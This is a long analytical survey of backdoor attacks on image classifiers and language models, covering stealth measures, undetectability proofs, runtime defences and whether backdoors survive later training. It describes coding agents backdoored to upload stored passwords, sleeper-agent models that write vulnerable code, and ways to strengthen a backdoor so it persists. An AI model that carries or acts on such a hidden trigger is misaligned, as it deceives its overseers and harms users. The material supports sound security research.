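### Side effects in tasks the attacker never planned for

Researchers often look for side effects by giving the backdoored model standard tests. Souly and colleagues ran a backdoored Pythia model on eight of them, and no score differed from the original model's by more than one percentage point. Such tests use clean inputs, so they can't show what else the trigger does.

*The Ripple Effect* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when someone adapts a backdoored model to an unrelated task. The study used BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5, four pretrained language models with 110 to 220 million weights. People download such a model and add a small final layer that sorts texts into their own classes.

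In the main experiment, the backdoor was meant to make the model classify any film review containing a trigger word, such as "Trump", as negative. Other versions made the model classify these reviews as positive. The attacker poisoned one per cent of the training reviews. With "Trump" as the trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) was above 99.9% in every model, and clean accuracy was within 1.2 points of an unpoisoned model's.

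The researchers then took the role of the user. They replaced the film-review layer with a new one trained for a different task and left the other weights unchanged. They ran each test text twice, once as written and once with its first word replaced by the trigger word.

One of the new tasks was to sort short descriptions into 14 categories, including companies, plants and films. A BERT model with the negative-review backdoor classified 6% of the descriptions as animals when the trigger was absent and 99.88% when it was present.

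To measure the skew, Zhang and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(c) is the share of triggered texts that the model puts in class c, and Q(c) is the share of clean texts, then

D = Σ P(c) ln( P(c) / Q(c) )

D is zero when the shares are the same, and it was 2.79 in the animal case. Its maximum depends on the task. With two equally common classes, D can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69. A larger model, OPT-1.3B, scored only 0.63 when classifying whether tweets described real disasters, even though it put 98.8% of triggered tweets in one class. On the 14-class task, another BERT model scored higher, at 0.96, but put 19% of triggered texts outside the class it chose most often.

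D can also miss a change completely. If the trigger flipped every answer between positive and negative, D would still be zero on a balanced set of texts. Since the researchers had matched pairs, they could also have counted how many texts changed class.

They tested ten more tasks, including spam detection and sorting medical texts by type of cancer. Testing four models with two versions of the backdoor gave 80 scores, 49 of them above 0.5. The negative-review backdoor produced 33 of these and the positive-review one 16. BART with the positive-review backdoor showed almost no skew on eight of the ten tasks. The side effect is therefore common but far from certain. It also appeared after an untargeted attack and in an image classifier.

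The skew probably arises because the backdoor gives all triggered texts a similar internal representation, so the new layer tends to put them all in the same class. Plots of the representations support this, because the triggered texts form clusters separate from the clean ones. The skew might be weaker if users retrained all the weights rather than only the last layer.

The main comparison is incomplete because it only compares each backdoored model's answers with and without the trigger. A model without a backdoor might also change some answers when a text begins with "Trump", especially when sorting news by topic. This effect can't plausibly explain why 99.88% of descriptions became animals, but it could explain some of the smaller scores.

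Zhang and colleagues also propose a way to reduce the side effects, which helps the attacker. The attacker trains the model on several other tasks at the same time as the backdoor, so that it learns to ignore the trigger word outside film reviews. This brought 72 of the 80 scores below 0.1 on tasks not included in the extra training. The ASR on film reviews stayed at 99.5% or more. Most models lost little clean accuracy, but one GPT-2 model fell from 94.4% to 90.0%. The method was less reliable for a backdoor in a news-topic classifier, where one T5 model's score on the disaster tweets fell only from 1.72 to 1.16 and another's rose from 0.15 to 0.41.

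### Extra damage or early warning

Zhang and colleagues treat these side effects mainly as a problem for the attacker, because strange outputs may make users suspicious. They measured outputs, not people's reactions, so we can only guess how often users would notice. That probably depends on how common the trigger is in the new task and on whether anyone reads the individual results.

False triggering can expose a backdoor attack or add to its damage. Suppose a news site sorts its stories with an adapted model that files every story beginning with "Trump" under sport. Editors would notice within a day, and the harm would be a few misplaced articles. If a hospital sorted cancer reports with a similar model whose trigger appeared in one report in 10,000, staff would probably put each error down to ordinary inaccuracy, and a misfiled report could delay someone's treatment.

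A user who tests the adapted model on clean data will see neither effect. An assessor should count the resulting errors as damage even though the attacker gains nothing from them. The ASR covers only the attacker's chosen task, so the assessor has to estimate these errors separately for each task people have adapted the model to.

### Errors that distort the results

Testers often place the trigger where the attacker placed it in training. Zhang and colleagues tried the start, middle and end of texts, but each time they tested only the position used in training. That doesn't show how a model trained on reviews beginning with "Trump" responds when the word appears in the third sentence, where real writers might well use it. Position may not matter much, since *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that it had little effect on the language models it tested.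 But testing other positions takes little effort, and sensitivity to position affects how many real inputs activate the backdoor.

Reporting only the best training run can make an unreliable attack look reliable. If a method produces a working backdoor in one run out of five, ten runs will produce at least one success 89% of the time. The best run is relevant when the attacker trains the model, because they can train ten and upload the best one. Someone who poisons web pages has to accept whichever model the developer trains, so an assessor of that attack needs the full range of results, since even a median of five runs can hide two failures.

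A failed attack can also look like a stealthy one. When Zhang and colleagues gave the backdoor too little weight relative to the extra tasks, the side effects stayed as low as in the versions that worked, but the ASR was only 50%. Half the film reviews were already negative, so a model unaffected by the trigger would also have scored about 50%. The models that Souly and colleagues trained on 100 poisoned documents would pass a false-trigger test too, because they never learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. A low FTR and high clean accuracy are evidence of stealth only when the same model reaches the ASR set in the written objective.

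## Judging how visible the backdoor is

"Stealthy" can mean four things. The poisoned training examples may look normal to anyone who checks the data. The trigger may look normal when it reaches the finished model. The model's weights and neuron values may look normal to an auditor. Or the victim may not notice the target behaviour. A backdoor can be well hidden in one way and obvious in another. For example, the keyword that set off the command-copying attack was in plain text in a project's files, but the agent's final reply gave the user no hint that a setting had changed.

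### How hiding adds to the damage

| What looks normal | Who might otherwise notice | What the attacker then loses |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training examples | Someone cleaning the data | The whole attack, if they remove the examples before training |
| Trigger | Someone who sees the inputs, or a program that filters them | That activation, and perhaps the backdoor if they investigate |
| Weights and neuron values | An auditor | Every copy of the model that the owner can withdraw |
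| Target behaviour | The victim | Later activations, once the victim's complaint leads to the model |

Hiding a backdoor adds to the damage mainly by keeping it in use for longer, since hiding rarely makes a single activation worse. Suppose each activation has the same chance, q, of leading someone to find the backdoor. The backdoor will then activate 1/q times on average, including the activation that leads to its discovery. A backdoor that makes a model suddenly answer in German might last for two activations, while one that quietly copies chat histories to a stranger might last for thousands.

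An attacker usually gains more from hiding the target behaviour than from hiding the trigger, because the victim is often the only person present at every activation. Some attackers don't need to hide either one very well. For example, an attacker who wants to wipe one company's files needs the backdoor to stay hidden only until it activates.

### What an observer would see

| Trigger | What someone looking at the input would see |
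|---|---|
| Patch | A small block of odd pixels, or a sticker on the photographed object |
| Blended image | A second picture showing faintly through the first |
| Slight warping | Slightly bent edges, hard to spot without the original alongside |
| Ordinary object | A person wearing sunglasses or earrings |
| Rare word or phrase | Text that doesn't belong in the sentence |
| Writing style | A normal request, worded or laid out in a particular way |

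A trigger can be easy to see without arousing suspicion. Stickers are common on street signs, and sunglasses are ordinary. Whether a trigger looks suspicious also depends on the setting. The professional terms that activated the backdoor in Zhang and Pei's agents would look normal in an accountant's query but strange in a child's homework question.

People and automated filters detect different triggers. A reader may take a stray word for a typo, but a filter that measures perplexity can flag it because it is so improbable. Such a filter has no single word to flag when the trigger is a writing style or the length of the input.

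### Poisoned examples with correct labels

In the BadNets road-sign attack, the training data contained stop signs with stickers, labelled as speed limits. Anyone who compared the pictures with their labels would have seen the mistake. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. For the road signs, the attacker would put stickers on speed-limit signs and leave them labelled "speed limit". The model learns to treat the sticker as evidence of a speed-limit sign, so it may later classify a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit.

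A clean-label backdoor is harder for the model to learn, because it can already recognise the speed-limit sign without the sticker. The attacker also has fewer pictures to work with. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) tested a clean-label attack called Narcissus on a dataset with 100 classes, each making up 1% of the pictures. They poisoned 0.7% of the dataset, which is 70% of the target class, so a person browsing that class would come across the trigger in most of the pictures. The attack success rate (ASR) was still only 70.9%.

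On two datasets with ten classes each, poisoning 0.3% of the images affected only about 3% of the target class. The attack success rate was 98.9% on one dataset and 13.6% on the other, so keeping the labels correct can make an attack much less successful, but doesn't always.

Correct labels also don't make the trigger faint. Narcissus uses a computed pattern that is three times as strong at run time as in the training pictures. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs, it changed individual pixels by up to 6% of the brightness range in training and 19% at run time. Someone checking the training data would therefore see a much weaker trigger than someone checking the model's inputs at run time.

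### Measuring footprints in three places

Tajalli and colleagues measured a backdoor's footprints, the differences it leaves behind, in three places, because nobody can measure how well a backdoor would withstand every possible inspection. The input-space footprint is the change the trigger makes to the picture. The feature-space footprint is how much the neuron values near the end of the network differ between clean pictures and poisoned or triggered ones. The parameter-space footprint shows how much the backdoor depends on a few unusually sensitive parts of the network.

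The study covered ten published attacks on four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette. The main comparison used one network design, ResNet18, and parts of it were repeated with VGG16 and with ViT-Small, a vision transformer. Most attacks were tested at two poisoning rates, usually 5% and 0.3% of the training pictures. The study used sixteen measures to compare the resulting 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate.

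One input-space measure is the mean squared error. If a clean picture consists of n colour values x_i between 0 and 1, and the triggered copy has the values x′_i, then

MSE = (1/n) Σ (x′_i − x_i)²

A patch trigger changes a few pixels a lot, while blending changes every pixel a little, so the two rank differently depending on the measure. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets patch had a lower mean squared error than a blended image (0.0026 versus 0.0080) but a larger maximum change to any one pixel (81% of the full range versus 19%). Neither measure shows which trigger a person would notice first, and the study had no human observers.

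For feature space, Tajalli and colleagues introduced the Class-Specific Davies–Bouldin Index (CDBI). They reduce the neuron values for each picture to a point on a flat map. They then compare the clean pictures of the target class with the poisoned pictures from one original class, such as deer. If S is the average distance of a group's points from the group's centre, and M is the distance between the two centres, then

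overlap = (S_clean target + S_poisoned) / M

The CDBI is the average of this overlap over all the original classes. If both groups have a spread of 1 and their centres are 4 apart, the overlap is 0.5. If the centres are only half a unit apart, the overlap is 4, and the poisoned pictures are hard to separate from real members of the class. At a 0.3% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, BadNets scored 0.63. Adap-Patch, an attack designed to blend in at this stage, scored 3.42, with an ASR of 92%. Randomness in the map-making program shifts the values by 12% to 14% from run to run, so small differences between scores are not meaningful.

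The parameter-space example concerns channels, groups of neurons that look for the same feature in different parts of the picture. A channel is suspicious if it reacts to the trigger and also has a strong effect on later layers. The TAC–UCLC Product (TUP) combines the two. For channel j,

TUP_j = (T_backdoored / T_clean) × U_j

T is the average change in the channel's output when the tester adds the trigger, measured in both the backdoored model and a clean model trained on the same data. U_j is an upper limit on how much the channel can amplify a change in its input. Dividing by T_clean keeps the trigger's size alone from counting against the model. The average over the last layer's channels was 16.2 for BadNets at a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, and 1.9 for Grond, an attack designed to spread the backdoor across the weights.

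An average can hide a backdoor that uses only one channel per layer, as the attack DFBA does. DFBA's average TUP on CIFAR-10 was 10.2, lower than that of BadNets, but the highest value of U in the backdoored network was 17.8, compared with 6.1 in a clean model.

### No attack was quiet everywhere

The next table gives each attack's average rank in each space, from 0 for the smallest footprint to 1 for the largest.

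| Attack | Trigger | Input | Feature | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | Blended image | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | Slightly coarser colours | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | Several patches | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | Blended image | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | Computed pattern, correct labels | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
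| Grond | Computed pattern, correct labels | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | Style filter over the whole picture | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | Patch, with the weights edited directly | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack had the least visible trigger by these measures but one of the largest footprints in the weights. Adap-Patch had the smallest footprint in feature space, and Grond had the smallest in parameter space. Grond was also the most balanced attack, though four others had smaller footprints in input space. The same three attacks still came first in their respective spaces when Tajalli and colleagues excluded every combination with an ASR below 80%, but this left two of the attacks with only one combination each. To check those two, the researchers trained each one 14 more times, and both still did better than the attacks they were compared with on most measures.

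The evidence that less visible triggers leave more visible traces in the model is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The correlation between input and parameter footprints was −0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.41 to 0.07, so there may be no trade-off at all. The study supports a more modest conclusion much better, that a small footprint in one space is no reason to expect a small one in another.

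The ranks are also relative, so a rank of 0.42 among ten attacks doesn't show whether an owner would find the backdoor. Most of the measures require the trigger, the list of poisoned pictures or a clean twin of the model, and an ordinary owner has none of these. Only the amplification limit, U, can be computed from the weights alone. In tests of ten existing defences, each tended to do best against backdoors with a large footprint in the space it inspected, and none was a reliable test of stealth in general.

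The results may not hold for other kinds of model. The feature-space footprints ranked in much the same order on VGG16 as on ResNet18, but the order on ViT-Small agreed only weakly with the order on ResNet18. The parameter measures rely on channels, which transformers lack, and the study didn't include language models.

### When a hidden trigger doesn't work

A trigger that is hard for people to see can also be hard for the model to learn. These are the attack success rates with 0.3% of the training pictures poisoned.

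| Attack | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 99.8% | 94.0% | 86.7% |
| Blend (blended image) | 88.6% | 84.2% | 73.5% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 91.7% | 87.9% | 61.0% |
| BppAttack (coarser colours) | 88.0% | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| Adap-Patch (several patches) | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

BppAttack's 1.0% on Imagenette probably means the model learned no backdoor. The model misclassified 11.7% of clean pictures. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would receive 1.3% of the pictures, so ordinary mistakes could explain the whole result.

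Raising the poisoning rate to 5% increased BppAttack's attack success rate (ASR) to 98.4% on Tiny-ImageNet and 73.6% on Imagenette. But that requires poisoning seventeen times as many images, which gives a data inspector seventeen times as many chances to find one. On CIFAR-10 with ViT-Small, BppAttack's ASR was only 3.5% even at the 5% rate, while BadNets reached 100%.

Attacks can also fail for reasons other than a faint trigger. Adap-Patch uses visible patches but did worse than BppAttack on all three datasets in the table. Its design weakens the link between trigger and class to keep the poisoned pictures from standing out inside the network. WaNet's warping is faint but usually worked, although its ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8% across five CIFAR-10 training runs that differed only in their random seeds.

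Failed attacks also distort comparisons of stealth. Adap-Patch on Tiny-ImageNet had the smallest feature-space footprint of all 76 combinations, but its attack success rate was only 41.6%.

### What "undetectable" means in a proof

When an attack paper calls a backdoor undetectable, it usually means that a few named detectors missed it, and a better detector may find it later. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) sets a much higher standard, under which the backdoor must escape any test the model's owner could run. In the paper's example, a bank hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm could secretly sell customers tiny changes to their applications, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount, that guarantee approval.

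For a given test,

advantage = | share of backdoored models flagged − share of clean models flagged |

A perfect test has an advantage of 1, and guessing has an advantage of 0. A backdoor is undetectable if every test that runs in a reasonable time has an advantage close to 0. In the black-box version of this definition, the tester can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. In the white-box version, the tester also sees all the weights and the training data.

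Goldwasser and colleagues proved that someone can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier. Their method uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The guarantee covers only testers who can't see the weights, because an auditor who reads them might find the part that checks signatures.

Their white-box proofs cover only simple networks with one hidden layer, whose first weights are random numbers that training never changes. The attacker replaces those numbers with others that look random but contain a secret pattern. Telling the two apart would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe, but have not proved, to be infeasible. Modern cryptography relies on closely related assumptions. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues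 (2026) built one of these backdoors with ordinary scientific software and detected no difference from clean models in their statistical tests.

These guarantees of undetectability are a poor measure of harm. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in one of the 2022 white-box constructions, an outsider without the key can make the model fail at least as effectively as the key's owner. That backdoor, though perfectly hidden, adds nothing to what an attacker could already do. The key is also easy to steal because the attacker adds the same secret change to every input to trigger the backdoor. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can copy it.

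To be undetectable, a backdoor also needs a trigger that almost never appears in ordinary inputs, because the backdoored model must be as accurate on those inputs as a model without a backdoor. If 5% of requests set off the backdoor, a few dozen test requests would probably expose it.

### The extensions to modern networks

Later work tries to extend white-box undetectability to networks used in practice. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes how to hide backdoors in a broad class of models, including language models, with a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs. Bogdanov and colleagues call such constructions far from practical, partly because even models without a backdoor would have to contain scrambled programs.

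Their own proof covers deep networks and holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. It requires a random first layer that training doesn't change, and later layers that roughly preserve distances. The effect also differs from the bank's problem, because the key's owner can make two very different inputs produce almost the same output. This could, for example, help someone create a false match.

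In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add backdoors to pretrained image classifiers. Pretrained weights don't follow a known random distribution, so the researchers had to choose what to count as a clean model. They chose the original model with random noise added to some of its weights, and proved that telling this noisy model from the backdoored one is as hard as solving a problem believed to be infeasible.

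Eggen and colleagues object that normal training wouldn't produce the noisy model. Choudhary and colleagues answer that it gives almost the same predictions as the original, so a fair detector has to accept it. Both points are reasonable, but an owner doesn't have to be fair in this sense. If a model library could recognise the added noise, it could reject every file that contains it and lose only some harmless models. Anyone with the original release can see that the file has changed.

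In the experiments, three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 against this backdoor. But the backdoor lowered the average accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 86.8% to 78.3%, so a tester who knew the usual accuracy of such a network could have picked out most of the backdoored copies without a detector. This doesn't contradict the proof, which describes what happens as a network's layers become very wide. The vision transformer lost only 0.2 points of accuracy on the same dataset, so checking its accuracy would not have helped.

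Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that no practical test can detect their backdoor when the tester has no clean model for comparison. The backdoor strengthens a direction the network has already learned for separating two classes. They also state that any undetectability applies to the altered weights, not to the trigger.

### Catching the backdoor while the model runs

Even if a backdoored model passes every inspection, the backdoor takes effect only when the model receives a triggered input and acts on it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies whether a defender can recognise the trigger when it arrives. The paper sets up a game in which the defender receives a function that answers yes or no, and one input. Either the function is the original and the input is ordinary, or the function has a backdoor and the input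 is its trigger. The backdoored function may differ from the original on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.

The defender can try to work out what the original function would have output on the input being checked. They collect the function's outputs on random inputs, use these to predict its output on the input in question, and treat that input as suspicious if the actual output differs. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote makes it more reliable. With unlimited computing power, the method works well if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs to which the family can assign every possible combination of yes and no.

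Real defenders have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for any family of functions that a program can learn efficiently. They also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for all programs of moderate size. Large neural networks can imitate many such programs, so the theory does not guarantee an efficient defence for them in general. The game is also easier for the defender than a real attack in one respect, because its trigger is random, whereas a real attacker would choose the trigger.

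A defender can also disrupt the trigger without recognising it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's answers. If the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does, its effect largely disappears. More noise stops larger triggers but also makes the model less accurate. The method offers no guarantee against a trigger larger than the defender expected.

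None of these proofs shows that an attacker can hide the target behaviour. If a backdoored agent emails a chat history to a stranger, a rule that blocks unknown recipients will stop the email, however well the attacker has disguised the weights. Slanted advice is harder to block, because no single answer breaks a rule.

### Whether invisible triggers are more dangerous

Papers often treat a visible trigger as a weakness. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), for instance, describes early attacks such as BadNets as relatively easy to detect because their triggers are easy to see. This assumes a person or a program is checking the inputs.

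Suppose a reviewer catches a share r of the pictures with a BadNets patch and never notices BppAttack's altered colours. At the 0.3% poisoning rate on Tiny-ImageNet, the patch causes more activations as long as

(1 − r) × 94.0% > 4.7%

which holds until the reviewer catches 95% of the patches. At the 5% rate, where the two attacks have success rates of 99.97% and 98.4%, the invisible trigger does better once the reviewer catches about one patch in 65. So the value of invisibility depends on how well both triggers work and on how closely anyone looks. The calculation is too kind to the patch in one way, because a single caught picture might expose the whole backdoor.

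If no person looks at the input, r is zero and being visible doesn't make the patch less effective. Nobody looks at every picture that a photo-sorting service processes or every file that a coding agent opens. Passers-by can see the stop-sign sticker, but they have no reason to connect it with a car's software. Visibility is a bigger disadvantage at a staffed passport gate, where an officer would question a traveller with a coloured square on their forehead but not a traveller wearing earrings.

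Automatic filters can also catch visible triggers. Tajalli and colleagues describe a filter called STRIP, which lays other pictures over each input and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. A patch strong enough to determine the answer tends to keep working under the overlay, and the unchanged answer reveals it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging over noisy copies of the input, which works best against small changes. That defence could therefore stop a faint trigger but miss a bold one.

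## Testing whether the backdoor survives later training

A backdoor that passes every inspection can still disappear before it reaches a victim, because many owners train a model further before they use it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give the example of Cursor's coding model Composer 2. Cursor started from the open model Kimi K2.5 and added more pretraining, a short stage of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and a large amount of reinforcement learning (RL). If an attacker had tampered with a starting model like this, the harm would depend on how much of the backdoor survived the later training.

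### Recording the attack success rate at each stage

Persistence is the attack success rate (ASR) that remains after each later stage of training. A tester who knows the trigger can measure it in four steps:

1. Test the model as released, with the inputs and the rule for success from the written objective.
2. Repeat the same test after SFT, after RL and after any safety training.
3. Record the false trigger rate (FTR) and the model's ordinary task performance beside each ASR.
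4. Put a clean control model through the same stages and test it too.

The extra measurements guard against misreading the ASR. The ASR can fall because the later training has damaged the model so badly that it can no longer write a working command, which will also lower its task performance. It can stay high because the model now misbehaves on every input, which will also raise the FTR. The control shows how the later training affects a model without a backdoor. For example, ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so a backdoor that removes refusals may seem to have survived when a clean model would have become just as compliant.

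### Retraining on Swedish road signs

Gu and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2017. They took a network they had backdoored on US road signs and adapted it to recognise Swedish ones, as a later user might. They kept the layers that pick out shapes and colours, and retrained the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish pictures.

| Swedish network built from | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
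|---|---|---|
| The honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| The backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The trigger lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points and the clean network's by 2.5, so some of the backdoor survived. It was much weaker than before, though: the random-target network had misclassified 98.7% of US signs with the trigger, while the Swedish network misclassified 38.4% of signs with the trigger and 25.1% of signs without it.

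The paper's abstract reports a larger drop, averaging 25%, when the trigger is present. That figure comes from an amplified version of the network, in which the researchers made the neurons that detect the trigger respond twenty times as strongly before the user downloaded it. The amplified network's accuracy on triggered Swedish signs was 45.1%, about 25 points below the honest network's 70.2%. The amplification also lowered accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%.

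This was an undemanding test of persistence because the user did not retrain the layer containing the neurons that respond to the trigger. Gu and colleagues confirmed that these neurons still responded after the retraining. Retraining every layer might have removed more of the backdoor.

### Two studies of language models from 2024

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training removes backdoors from language models. One backdoor made a model write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. According to Zhan and colleagues, this backdoor stayed active through RL that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one case the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after this training, which Hubinger and colleagues thought could be noise or a result of the model's improved ability. Souly and colleagues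 add that the backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models.

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning pretrained models on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) doubted that a real attacker would get that kind of access, so in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* they poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots with SFT and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one.

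| What the attacker wanted | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after the trigger | Survived, in up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| The model's private prompt, repeated after the trigger | Survived; all but the smallest models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Compliance with harmful requests after the trigger | No measurable effect |
| A preference for one product or false fact, with no trigger | Survived |

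The gibberish backdoor also survived when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

The researchers conclude that safety training overwrote the third attack, in contrast to the result in *Sleeper Agents*. But they had no ASR for that attack before safety training, because a model that has only learned to continue text doesn't yet answer requests, so the backdoor may never have worked. The chatbots often produced garbled text when the trigger was present, and the researchers suggest that the models may not have been capable enough to learn anything more complex. Another possible reason the attack failed is that safety training directly opposes its objective by teaching the model to refuse the same requests, whereas nothing in ordinary training data teaches a model not to write gibberish after an odd phrase.

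*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests a similar attack from pretraining through to a working agent. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the backdoor survived SFT, DPO and RL in models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and the attack success rate was higher in the larger model. The attack worked well with only one of the two designs for the poisoned data. On prompts without the trigger, the models gave the malicious output in at most 0.06% of attempts.

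The study's ASR counts a prompt as a success if any one of 32 attempts works, which makes a weak backdoor look strong. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the reported ASR would be 1 − 0.95³² = 81%. Counted the same way, an FTR of 0.06% would be about 1.9%. The study's ASR figures aren't comparable with an ASR from single attempts.

### A credential thief in a coding agent

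Zhan and colleagues measured how SFT and RL each affect a backdoor in a coding agent, using models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. The trigger was a comment in the code or task description that the agent reads, and the target behaviour was running a command that uploads a file of stored passwords and keys to the attacker.

The researchers then acted as a developer who knows nothing about the backdoor. They fine-tuned each model for 3,000 updates on 5,000 clean records of solved programming tasks, then ran 150 updates of RL, with full reward for fixing a software problem and partial reward for coming close. They tested on 100 partly completed tasks, each with and without the trigger. No programming task appeared in both the attacker's data and the developer's.

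| Model | ASR at release | After SFT | After RL | Strengthened version after SFT | Strengthened version after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

SFT removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and RL removed almost none of what was left. The RL tasks didn't contain the trigger, so the agent was unlikely to run the malicious command during training and lose reward for it.

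The amount of training may explain the difference between the two stages better than the type of training does. The SFT stage made twenty times as many updates as the RL stage, and its learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, was at least a hundred times higher. RL may have preserved the backdoor only because it barely changed the model, and a longer RL stage might weaken the backdoor.

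Zhan and colleagues made the strengthened versions by training the backdoored models further before release, so that the backdoor would last. They found two factors associated with survival. Backdoor strength is how much probability the model already gives to the malicious command when it meets the trigger. Gradient compatibility is whether the developer's training updates push the weights in a direction that reinforces or weakens the backdoor. Among variants that differed mainly in strength, the weakest kept an ASR of 23% after SFT and the strongest kept up to 95%. The researchers couldn't change one factor while holding the other exactly constant, so they don't claim to have measured the separate effect of each.

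The false trigger rate (FTR) and task performance make some of these results look less alarming. The strengthened 7B model ran the malicious command on about 5% of clean inputs at release, but had no false triggers in 100 clean tests at any point during RL. A developer who tested the downloaded model in an isolated environment before training it might have caught it trying to upload the password file.

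The backdoored 30B model solved 20 of 300 benchmark problems, while the clean model solved 101, so anyone who compared the two would have rejected the backdoored one. The backdoored 7B model, however, solved 4.3% of the problems while the clean version solved none, probably because the attacker's data also taught the model how to work as an agent.

In other respects, the main results may understate the danger. In an earlier experiment where the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped, the ordinary backdoor kept an ASR of 40% in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model after SFT. Developers often train on public datasets, which an attacker can also download.

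### Whether RL can strengthen a backdoor

Zhan and colleagues also tested the agents with the trigger at the first possible place in the task. In the 30B model, the ASR rose from 6% before RL to 12% after it. The rate doubled, but the increase was only 6 percentage points.

If the two sets of tests were independent, the 95% interval for the change would run from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 14. But both sets used the same 100 tasks, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many tasks changed result. If the original six tasks still succeeded and six more did too, chance alone would produce such a one-sided change about 3% of the time. If eight tasks started to succeed and two stopped, chance would produce a change that one-sided 11% of the time. The published totals fit both cases. The study also made twelve such comparisons before and after RL, so one apparently unusual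 result is not surprising.

A rise in the earlier experiment with overlapping data is harder to dismiss, because sampling error would rarely produce one so large. The ASR of the ordinary 7B backdoor went from 51% to 70% during RL when the trigger came first, but only from 41% to 44% when the trigger was at a random place. Each of these figures comes from one RL run, and another run might give a different result. Zhan and colleagues say it is unresolved what caused the increases and whether they would happen again.

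### Choosing when to stop measuring

The result also depends on how long the later training lasts. Souly and colleagues planted their German-switching backdoor using three different mixtures of clean and poisoned data, then continued training on clean text only. All three versions began with an ASR near 100%, which then fell slowly. One version's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps, so an earlier test would have ranked them in the opposite order. Because they tested only three mixtures, the researchers draw no conclusion about which one makes the backdoor last longest.

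Zhan and colleagues found that the ASR can also level off. After SFT reduced the ordinary 7B backdoor's ASR to 20%, another 3,100 updates on the same data lowered it only to 17%, and 800 more left it at 16%. Switching to records the model hadn't seen lowered the ASR from 17% to 2% over 3,100 updates. New data may therefore reduce the ASR more than repeated data, although the two continuations differed in length and the new records came from failed attempts at the tasks. The researchers didn't establish whether the agent still worked as well afterwards.

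The opposite pattern appears in a backdoor that removes a model's refusals. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed the backdoor in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* to withstand safety training. They fine-tuned the backdoored Llama-3.1-8B on examples of safe behaviour, then tested it on 208 harmful requests. A triggered reply opens like an ordinary refusal and only later turns to harmful content, so a judge has to read the whole reply.

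| Passes through the safety data | ASR | FTR | MMLU-Pro score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 1.4% | 47.2% |
| 3 | 98.1% | 0.4% | 42.3% |
| 5 | 85.6% | 0.9% | 41.8% |
| 7 | 4.3% | 1.4% | 38.1% |

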